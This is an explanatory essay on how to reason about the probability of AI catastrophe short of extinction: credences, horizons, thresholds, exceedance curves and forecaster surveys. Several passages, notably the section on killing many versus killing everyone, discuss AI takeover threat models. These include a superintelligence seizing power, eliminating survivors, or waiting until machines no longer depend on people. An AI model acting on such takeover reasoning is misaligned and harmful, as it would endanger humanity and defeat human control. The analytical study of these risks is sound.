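# The probability of AI catastrophe short of extinction: reasoning about small but real risks of large-scale harm

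## What it means to give AI catastrophe a small probability

Researchers, executives and professional forecasters often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, meaning harm far beyond that of an ordinary disaster. Some use the word to mean human extinction, while others mean an event that kills or ruins a great many people but leaves humanity able to recover. A person can take the second kind of catastrophe seriously without expecting it, as a homeowner does with fire, and without believing that AI will wipe out humanity. Stating this position clearly requires a few ideas from probability that are missing from much of the public argument about AI.

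That argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), the 27-year-old had spent three years working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the ...".

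Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. His reply, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), included the sentence that drew most of the attention: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that this could happen in the next few years. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was posting in a personal capacity.

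Many people took the probability Hubinger had stated as a prediction. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) presented Coxon as telling the public "just how much time we have left". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) used the future tense in its title and quoted the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon had reached "such a definitive conclusion" so soon after starting the job. Bremmer may have meant Coxon's verdict on the companies' conduct, which was definitive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributed the misunderstanding to a "probabilistic dialect" that researchers speak and most people do not. Researchers inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, but people outside hear it as a safety alarm.

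The alarm is reasonable, because a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies would be terrible news. But it is a mistake to infer that the speaker expects it to happen. Someone whose probability is just over 10% thinks it nearly 90% likely that AI will not kill everyone in the next ten years. Hubinger gave only a lower bound, though, and ">10%" is compatible with 11% or with 60%.

The size of a warning's audience is also weak evidence of whether the warning was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported over 100 million views of Coxon's post within days, against 6.1 million for a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Lichtenberg attributed the difference to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades spread true warnings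 as readily as false ones. The speakers' knowledge and incentives are better evidence. Insiders see models before the public does, but critics suspected the companies of talking up their products ahead of stock market listings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. That weakens the suspicion in his case, although he had worked there for only four months and still held equity in OpenAI.

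### Three claims

The position that concerns the rest of this subject is more modest than Hubinger's. It consists of three claims:

1. AI could cause harm on a very large scale.
2. The probability that it will do so is well below one half, but not negligible.
3. Neither of these claims implies that everyone will die.

People accept and reject these claims in different combinations. Someone may grant that the harm could be enormous but think the probability too small to bother with, as most people do with the impact of a large asteroid next year. Someone else may reject the second claim for the opposite reason, because they think catastrophe is more likely than not. The third claim matters because public debate tends to treat doubts about extinction as doubts about all serious harm from AI. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* is a counterexample.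 Newport, a computer scientist and severe critic of the Anthropic researchers' statements, does not believe that agents built on language models can by themselves become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence. He still thinks that companies that give unpredictable agents hacking tools and let them run for days without supervision could cause a great deal of harm, and he wants them to stop.

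A person can consistently believe that a catastrophe will probably not happen and that we should prepare for it. The first belief means that its probability is below one half. Whether to prepare also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and what preparation would require. People who insure a house against fire do not expect a fire. They would be right to bet against one at even odds, and they would still keep the policy. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still did not know how to make it safe. Few passengers would find the nine-in-ten chance of avoiding catastrophe reassuring.

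The usual way to combine probability with severity is to calculate the expected loss: multiply the probability of each possible outcome by the size of its loss and add up the results. Suppose that over ten years there is a 90% chance of no disaster, a 9% chance of one that kills a million people, and a 1% chance of one that kills 100 million. The expected loss is 0.09 × 1 million plus 0.01 × 100 million, or 1.09 million deaths. The most likely outcome is that nobody dies, but more than nine tenths of the expected loss comes from the outcome with a 1% chance, which is why people who reason this way spend so much time on events they think unlikely.

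Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, applies the same arithmetic to extinction. Gowers, a mathematician, was unsure how worried to be, but he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because the stakes were so high. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This figure treats 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point and multiplies it by the world's population. The same reduction in the probability of an event that killed a tenth of humanity would save over 800,000 lives in expectation, so the expected benefit is large even for someone who doesn't believe AI could cause extinction. These figures don't show that any given measure would achieve the reduction, and there are respectable objections to letting expected loss settle a decision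 when the probabilities are very small.

### Credence and frequency

All of this assumes there is a number to multiply. For many risks, we can get one by counting. If 3 in every 1,000 machines of a certain type fail in their first year, 0.3% is a frequency that anyone with the records can check. Hubinger's figure is a credence, which is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences can apply to events that happen once or have never happened.

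Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to publishing such figures. Gold argues that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists who gave figures during the COVID pandemic had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. When the public hears "10%" from someone with a senior title in alignment science, it assumes a comparable body of evidence that doesn't exist.

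Gold is plainly right about the difference in evidence, and a speaker who offers a credence ought to say that it is one. The case against having a number at all is weaker. Gold allows that technical people can usefully put probabilities on beliefs to compare them and to revise them as information arrives. He also says that AI poses "serious risks", which is itself a judgement about probability and severity but leaves the reader to guess the size. A credence is also constrained, because it has to fit with the speaker's other credences (the chances of an event and of its absence must add up to 1) and should change when relevant evidence comes in. If someone makes many forecasts, an outsider can check whether about a tenth of the events they gave a 10% chance took place. A single forecast can't be checked this way, so if AI has killed nobody by 2036, that will not show that 10% was wrong.

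### Horizons and conditions

A probability of catastrophe means little without a horizon, the period it covers. The three Anthropic researchers each used a different one. Coxon's was the end of the decade, which on the usual reading is a little over four years away. Hubinger's was the next decade, which runs to September 2036, and Marks's was the next few years. Axios summarised all three as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which shortened Hubinger's horizon by more than half. Hubinger's probability for the shorter period might be a good deal lower.

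Most such figures also rest on a condition. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The overall probability of a catastrophe C can be split according to whether some development A takes place:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

Hubinger seems to see most of the risk in future systems. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that "the risk from present models is low", and GDN Online reported the worry that AI might soon develop and improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 50% chance to self-improving superintelligence within ten years, a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and a 0.2% chance if it does not. The total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.002, or about 10%. A second person who thinks superintelligence is 90% likely, but catastrophe only 11% likely if it comes,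 will also arrive at about 10%. They reach the same total despite disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. If they learned that superintelligence was certain to arrive, the first person's estimate would double to 20%, while the second's would rise only to 11%.

People often mistake a conditional estimate of AI risk for an unconditional one. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone built it without more robust alignment. That leaves open how likely anyone is to build it that way. Christiano described the overall risk in milder terms. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

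### How risk accumulates

Small yearly risks add up over a long horizon, and there is a simple formula for how. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe in any one year, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is whatever is left:

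P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or 0.904, so the ten-year risk is 9.6%. Adding 1% ten times gives 10%, which is close enough for most purposes, but addition overstates the risk more over longer periods. Over a century, it gives 100%, while the actual risk is 63%.

The formula also runs backwards. Solving for p gives

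p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

and a 10% chance over ten years turns out to be about 1.05% a year if the risk is constant. On the same assumption, 10% over the decade from September 2026 comes to about 4.4% by the end of 2030. This is a useful habit when comparing figures, since a yearly risk of 1% and a ten-year risk of 10% can sound like very different opinions.

A constant yearly risk may be a fair approximation for a hazard whose causes change slowly, but it is a weaker assumption for AI, because AI and its safeguards change from month to month. When the risk varies, the total risk is 1 minus the product of each year's chance of avoiding catastrophe. A risk of 0.2% a year for five years and then 1.9% a year for five more comes to about 10% over the decade, with only about a tenth of that in the first half. If the order is reversed, the total is the same, but about nine tenths of the risk falls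 in the first five years. The figure "10% in ten years" does not distinguish between these cases, though they call for quite different timetables.

The risk can therefore be low now and much higher over the decade. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of the report's two internal reviewers, and his later figure concerned systems that did not yet exist.

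### Attitudes to the numbers

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected some of the best-known estimates of the chance of doom. At the high end, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%. At the low end, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Gold and others who reject such figures want researchers to describe how things could go wrong without giving percentages.

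Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, doesn't fit neatly into one of these camps. He has given a range of 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". These positions are consistent, because a guess can be the best credence a person has, and listeners can better judge how much weight to give it if he says it is a guess. A more practical problem is that Lichtenberg reported his range as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe, while Axios reported it as the odds of human extinction. The informal name for these numbers, p(doom), hides the difference, since some people use "doom" for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

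## Large-scale catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Philosophers distinguish between the outcomes called "doom" more carefully than people do in public debate. They care most about whether humanity could recover. A high death toll makes recovery harder but doesn't necessarily rule it out, and some outcomes would make recovery impossible even if nobody died.

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that threatens to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" prematurely or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe occurs when either of these happens. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On both definitions,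 extinction is only one way to lose that potential.

Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by whom they affect (one person, a local population or all of humanity) and how badly. Victims of an "endurable" risk can recover or find ways to cope, while a "terminal" risk kills them or irreversibly cripples their prospects. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. The paper defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal. For a single person, Bostrom counted a lifetime prison sentence as terminal, along with death and severe brain injury. Humanity could likewise suffer an existential catastrophe with everyone still alive.

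Extinction, the death of every human being, is the easiest of the terms to define. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. If humans died out but left behind AI systems that flourished, a strict reader might not count this as an existential catastrophe. The usual convention counts any human extinction as one.

"Global catastrophe" is the loosest term. Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) collected essays on hazards including nuclear war, biological weapons and AI. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, gives its threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Recent forecasting surveys use a much higher threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey, an event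 counts as a global catastrophe if, within five years, it kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, that is over 830 million deaths, more than 80 times the book's 10 million.

Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe over the same horizon. Extinction is also a global catastrophe in LEAP's sense if it happens within five years. A disaster that killed a billion people, about 12% of humanity, in that time would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent loss of control to AI could be existential without killing anyone, in which case it would not be a global catastrophe in LEAP's sense.

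People disagree about whether loss of control is an existential catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices; and loss of control, in which AI systems rule politically but may leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. They count only the first three as existential. On Bostrom's definition, the fourth would count too if AI rule permanently and drastically reduced what humanity could become. Cappelen and colleagues point out that doom is less probable when it is defined more strictly, so two people who give different probabilities may differ only in what they count as doom.

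Vredenburgh, a philosopher replying to their paper, would add a world in which AI systems take most of the resources and people survive with lives barely worth living. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, warned of extinction or similarly bad outcomes, and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complained about this, wondering what could be similarly bad. Vredenburgh's outcome is one answer. Permanent misery and permanent subjection are candidates, but Marks's phrase doesn't specify them.

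### Hard cases

Suppose that a pandemic kills exactly 10% of humanity. It would count as a global catastrophe on the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) sets the threshold at "at least 10%". It would not count under LEAP's threshold of "more than 10%". It is very unlikely to be an existential catastrophe, because the world's population grows by a little under 1% a year and at that rate would regain its former size in about 12 years. The pandemic might still contribute to an existential catastrophe later, for instance by setting off a war.

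A lasting world dictatorship is harder to classify. In an interview with Andersen (2012), Bostrom gave a permanent global totalitarian regime as an example of an existential catastrophe without extinction. Past tyrannies eventually fell, but new technology might make it much easier to find and remove dissidents. A regime that lasted 300 years and then collapsed would not be permanent, so it would be endurable in Bostrom's sense, however terrible for the ten or so generations who lived under it. People in a regime's first century would have no way of knowing whether it was permanent. A threshold based on deaths could miss both permanent and temporary regimes, and the Forecasting Research Institute has a separate AIRO forecast for human disempowerment.

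Whether a collapse with a slow recovery counts as existential depends on the definition. For an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the risk from AI. The project counted a collapse as unrecoverable only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. A dark age of 5,000 years, about as long as recorded history, would therefore be far too short to count as existential. Cappelen and colleagues, who look only a few thousand years ahead, would class it as near-extinction, and therefore as existential, if the population stayed very low throughout.

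The million-year rule also excludes outcomes that Bostrom's definition would include. Suppose AI systems permanently seized power, expanded the economy enormously and kept a few million people alive in comfort. Neither output nor population would be low enough to qualify. The rule is precise, but someone who mostly fears this kind of takeover could give a low probability under it and still be very worried.

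### How 25% became a probability of extinction

These outcomes are easily confused. At a conference in September 2025, for example, the journalist Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". The remarks Axios quoted don't give a time horizon or mention extinction.

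A year later, when the Forecasting Research Institute introduced AIRO, it wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It linked to the same Axios report, but the estimate reported there was not specifically about extinction and had no time frame.

The slip is understandable, because Axios had explained p(doom) to its readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity. It had done the same a few months earlier in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which put Amodei's estimate at 10–25%. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) took the September remark to include threats to societal systems and serious misuse as well as existential risks, while Windows Central (2025) wrote of AI "dooming us all". More recently, Axios has described his estimate as the probability of a "catastrophic outcome".

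Amodei's two percentages add up to 100, so, taken literally, his 25% covers every future that isn't very good, including extinction. Readers can infer only that he put the probability of extinction at no more than 25%, and it could have been much lower, such as 2%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a later essay of his as a warning of "civilization-level damage", which suggests that he has broader harms in mind too.

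The mistake also distorted the Institute's comparison of Amodei's figure with much lower expert forecasts of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. The Institute presented the gap as evidence that estimates of AI risk vary wildly. They do vary, but some of this gap exists because Amodei and the experts were estimating different things.

### Thresholds in deaths and dollars

Many working definitions of catastrophe avoid these philosophical problems by requiring either a certain number of deaths or a certain amount of financial damage. Dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied exchange rate, which determines which events qualify even if nobody believes a life is worth that amount.

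LEAP has a question of this kind about harm on a much smaller scale than its global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a ratio of $2 billion per death. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, uses a similar number of victims but a hundredth of the money. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. That is about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft that required more than 100 people for the same $1 billion, or about $10 million per person.

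The Californian definition is narrower in other respects. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. LEAP's forecasters most often expected their event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If a model made a mistake while running a power grid under human supervision and 200 people died, the event would meet LEAP's threshold but probably not SB 53's definition.

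Under SB 53, "loss of control" can also refer to a much smaller event. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured as a result, the developer must report it as a "critical safety incident". People use the same term for humanity permanently losing control over its future, which has little in common with such an incident.

AIRO's dollar value per death is far lower. For cumulative harm from AI incidents, the Forecasting Research Institute gives 100,000 deaths or $220 billion as an example of equivalent thresholds, which works out to $2.2 million per death. It warns that these are not forecasts of deaths alone. Many separate incidents can add up to the total.

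The lowest rate, $100,000 per death, comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it exceeded 1 million deaths or $100 billion. The study surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

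A threshold that joins a death limit and a money limit with "or" is met as soon as an event reaches either one. An event reaches the money limit first if its damage per death is higher than the implied rate, and the death limit first if it is lower. The last column of the table applies this to a hypothetical disaster that does $100 million of damage for each person it kills.

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Implied rate per death | Deaths when the imaginary disaster qualifies |
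|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion | 50 |
| SB 53 | more than 50 (or seriously injured) | more than $1 billion | about $20 million | about 10 |
| AIRO example | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million | 2,200 |
| Delphi study | more than 1 million | more than $100 billion | $100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Global catastrophe, 2008 definition | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million | 100,000 |

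In the Delphi study, this disaster counts as "catastrophic" at about a thousandth of the death toll in the definition. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would also qualify, as would a pandemic that killed 5 million. It would be hard to plan for both with the same measures, or to interpret a single probability of "catastrophe" without knowing how much of it came from each.

The full scale, which MIT FutureTech published with the results, covers ten types of harm, and its catastrophic level also includes total surveillance, authoritarian lock-in and a global breakdown of trust. If several types were possible, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached. The ratio of financial loss to casualties is about $1 million per casualty at the "substantial" level, but $10,000 per death at the top of the "severe" level, where the limits are 1 million deaths and $10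 billion. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They used the best scale they could find, and any scale that covers both privacy and mass death will have this kind of problem. The University of Queensland's (2026) public announcement was less careful. It listed the possible outcomes with "more than one million deaths" first, followed by the financial loss and the collapse of democracy, so a hurried reader could easily think the experts had estimated the probability of a million deaths.

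A definition that joins separate thresholds with "or" can exclude an incident that falls just short of each one. Adding the harms together avoids this. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, counts each death as $10 million of damage. An incident that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would therefore qualify, with a total of $1.3 billion. It would meet neither threshold in SB 53's definition, unless enough other people were seriously injured. This method required the market's creator to state the value assigned to each death, so others can dispute it.

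### Killing many and killing everyone

If AI could kill a great many people, it doesn't follow that it could kill everyone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, pressed this point two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). The case for extinction that Marcus attacks has four premises:

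1. AI systems try to take over the world.
2. These systems are superintelligent.
3. People cannot unplug them.
4. The motive to take over, together with superintelligence, is enough to bring about the death of every human being.

Marcus rejects the first premise for now and the near future. He thinks the second is false today but will presumably become true, and he is willing to accept the third for the sake of argument. He objects mainly to the fourth, which he says he has never seen anyone defend with sophistication. In his view, people who predict extinction underrate humanity and know nothing about how war works. But in his headline he denies only that extinction will happen by 2030, which leaves open most of the period that Hubinger's estimate covered.

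Some arithmetic supports him on the fourth premise. If a disaster came in rounds that each killed 90% of the people still alive, the first round would kill about 7.5 billion and leave 830 million. Five rounds would leave 83,000 people, and it would take ten to bring the expected number of survivors below one. Nine tenths of the deaths would come in the first round, but extinction would require the other nine. The later rounds would probably also be harder, because the survivors would tend to be people the disaster has trouble reaching, such as those who live in remote places, have immunity or have learned to hide.

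Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, give a further reason to doubt that AI would cause human extinction. They accept that AI could kill millions, for example through unexpected behaviour in an automated nuclear strike system, and they think a flawed and fairly unintelligent system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. But AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A system that killed everyone would lose these unless mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making already ran without human labour. Each step towards such an economy would also give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

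The best-known reply is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Marcus finds unconvincing on this point. Unlike a virus, a capable adversary could look for the people it missed. A superintelligence with its own aims would have a reason to deal with the survivors, since they might build a rival. Even if it ignored them, it could use up the land and energy they need. On this view, the first disaster only has to leave people too few and too disorganised to resist, and the AI can then wipe out the survivors, over decades if necessary.

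Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that they need to describe the method. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it. This is a fair answer to the demand for a detailed scenario, but it doesn't show that every position can be won. Even a perfect player can't checkmate with a lone king, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI would have enough resources to succeed.

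If an AI system attacked while it still needed people, it would probably fail along with them, after killing a great many. If it waited until machines could maintain machines, dependence would no longer protect anyone. In 2023, Richards and colleagues thought full automation unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that judgement needs revisiting as robots improve. It is also unclear whether people would use the checkpoints, because every step towards automation would make money for somebody. Dependence also restrains only a system that takes account of it, so a reckless or malfunctioning one could cause a large-scale catastrophe that it had no prospect of surviving.

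Extinction might not require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which millions of AI systems of roughly human ability control weapons and large parts of the economy, and conflict with people could destroy humanity. Benthall objects that whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for biologists, and that AI researchers have not shown that one could. He is right that their seniority in AI adds little weight to the biological part of their estimates.

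Some of the most worried people do not assert the fourth premise. Paul Christiano expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, and Axios reported that he added that "most people could die" in that event. In the terms used here, he expects an existential catastrophe under that condition and thinks a global catastrophe could accompany it, but he says nothing about extinction.

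### Whether a smaller disaster makes a larger one more likely

These arguments mostly assume that the end would come suddenly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk decisive and distinguishes it from accumulative risk. Vredenburgh compares decisive risk to nuclear war, which the few people who control the weapons could start deliberately, and accumulative risk to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes. Banks come to depend on one another and gradually lose the ability to absorb losses, until an event they could once have survived brings the system down. AI might weaken political, economic and military institutions in the same way as more of them come to rely on it.

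The distinction affects what to expect after a smaller AI disaster. Optimists expect it to serve as a warning. *AI Survival Stories* describes a ban on research into more powerful AI as one way for humanity to survive, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest using accidents to win support for it. Some LEAP forecasters similarly doubted that a catastrophe would ever reach 10% of the population, because they expected smaller events to prompt protective rules first. But Cappelen and colleagues also stress that a ban would need worldwide agreement, while each country and company would gain by continuing the research.

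Vredenburgh finds the warning theory plausible for decisive risks but much weaker for accumulative ones. Before the financial system reached its tipping point, a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter regulation. A society that copes well with early AI accidents might also wrongly conclude that it doesn't need stricter rules. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks now run to find weaknesses before a shock arrives. She also sees a moral problem in hoping for a useful accident, because a regulator who deliberately left safety rules weak so that a disaster would change minds would be using its victims as a means. The accident would also have to be bad enough to bring about a ban without itself being an existential threat.

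A disaster could also directly increase the risk of a worse one later, by leaving governments poorer, more hostile to one another or more dependent on AI for their defence. It is uncertain which effect would be larger. History could mislead us even if we had many cases to study, because a smaller disaster may change the later risk but is also evidence of how dangerous AI already was.

A smaller AI disaster can reduce the risk of a later existential catastrophe and still be evidence that the risk is high. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that AI is hard to control and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe. If AI is hard to control, the smaller disaster has a 50% chance of happening, and the later risk is 20% without it and 10% with it. If AI is fairly safe, the disaster has a 5% chance of happening, and the later risk is 1% without it and 0.5% with it. In both cases, the disaster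 halves the later risk by serving as a warning. Yet someone who learns only that the disaster has happened should put the later risk at about 7%, compared with about 3% if it has not, because the disaster makes it much more likely that AI is hard to control. The probability of existential catastrophe given a smaller disaster therefore can't show whether the disaster raises or lowers the later risk.

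### Parfit's two wars

How much worse extinction is than a vast catastrophe also depends on values. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Most people would agree that each is worse than the one before. Parfit asks whether the difference is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars.

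Parfit believed that most people would choose the first difference. If we count only deaths, they are right, because with today's population the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people and the second about 83 million more. But Parfit thought the second difference was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. The survivors of the first war might eventually rebuild, while the second war would end human history close to its beginning. He thought this should matter both to people who want as much happiness as possible and to those who care most about science, art and moral progress, which might advance much further.

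Some people disagree with Parfit because they deny that we wrong or harm anyone by failing to bring them into existence, so they don't count the billions who would never be born as victims. Others doubt his assumption that the survivors would recover. If the remaining 1% could never rebuild, the war that killed 99% would itself be an existential catastrophe, and it would already cause much of the loss that Parfit attributed to killing the last 1%.

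The same disagreement affects how people rank the risks from AI. A disaster that would kill a tenth of humanity and is ten times as likely as extinction has the same expected number of deaths among people now alive. Someone who counts only those deaths will worry about the two equally, while someone who agrees with Parfit will consider extinction the far greater danger.

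## What forecasters say at each level of harm

In surveys, forecasters now estimate the probability of AI disasters that would cause anything from 50 deaths to the end of humanity. Their answers range from well over 50% to well under 1%, depending mostly on the size of the disaster and the time horizon. These estimates are easier to understand as points on a curve than as rival predictions of "doom".

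### The exceedance curve

Choose a horizon, such as the end of 2050, and let X be the number of people that the deadliest AI-caused event before then kills. The exceedance probability of a threshold x is the probability that the death toll reaches or passes it:

S(x) = P(X ≥ x)

Plotting S(x) against x gives the exceedance curve. Its left end shows the probability of an event that kills at least a few people, and its right end shows the probability of extinction.

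The probability of an event that kills at least a given number of people cannot rise as that number rises, because an event that kills a billion people has also killed a million. Someone who puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%, but an AI event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by then at 3%, is therefore being inconsistent. Few people would make this mistake with the two questions side by side, but it is easy to make in interviews a year apart. Similarly, the probability of an event that kills at least a given number of people cannot fall as the time horizon gets longer. If every member of a panel gives answers that are consistent in both ways, the panel's medians (the middle answers when all are put in order) are consistent too.

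The curve also gives the probability that the death toll lands between x and a higher threshold y, which is S(x) − S(y). The ratio S(y)/S(x) is the probability that a disaster reaching x deaths also reaches y. The area under the whole curve is the expected number of deaths. In the earlier example, with a 9% chance of a million deaths and a 1% chance of 100 million, the curve is at 10% up to a million deaths and at 1% from there to 100 million. The area is therefore 0.10 × 1 million plus 0.01 × 99 million, or 1.09 million, as before.

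A single p(doom) gives at most one point on this curve, and people with the same p(doom) can have very different curves. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the probability of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1%. Ana puts the probability that AI will kill at least a million people by then at 2%, and Ben puts it at 30%. Ana believes a disaster on that scale would have an even chance of killing everyone, so she sees little value in stockpiles, spare hospital beds or backup power grids. Ben believes 29 in 30 such disasters would leave survivors, so he thinks these preparations could save many lives.

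### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The best recent figures for the left end of the curve come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of a panel of 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More than half of those experts were economists or staff at policy think tanks, and the rest were computer scientists or worked in industry.

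Wave 9, which asked about catastrophe, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would happen if it did happen. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures are approximate, since the product of two medians need not be the median of the products, but they can be compared with other surveys.

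Fifty deaths is a low threshold, since a single airliner crash could kill more people than that. Forecasters most often expected the event to involve infrastructure failures or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, and less often transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Most of these would be similar in size to past disasters but have a new cause. Someone can think such an event more likely than not and still give a very low probability to anything much worse.

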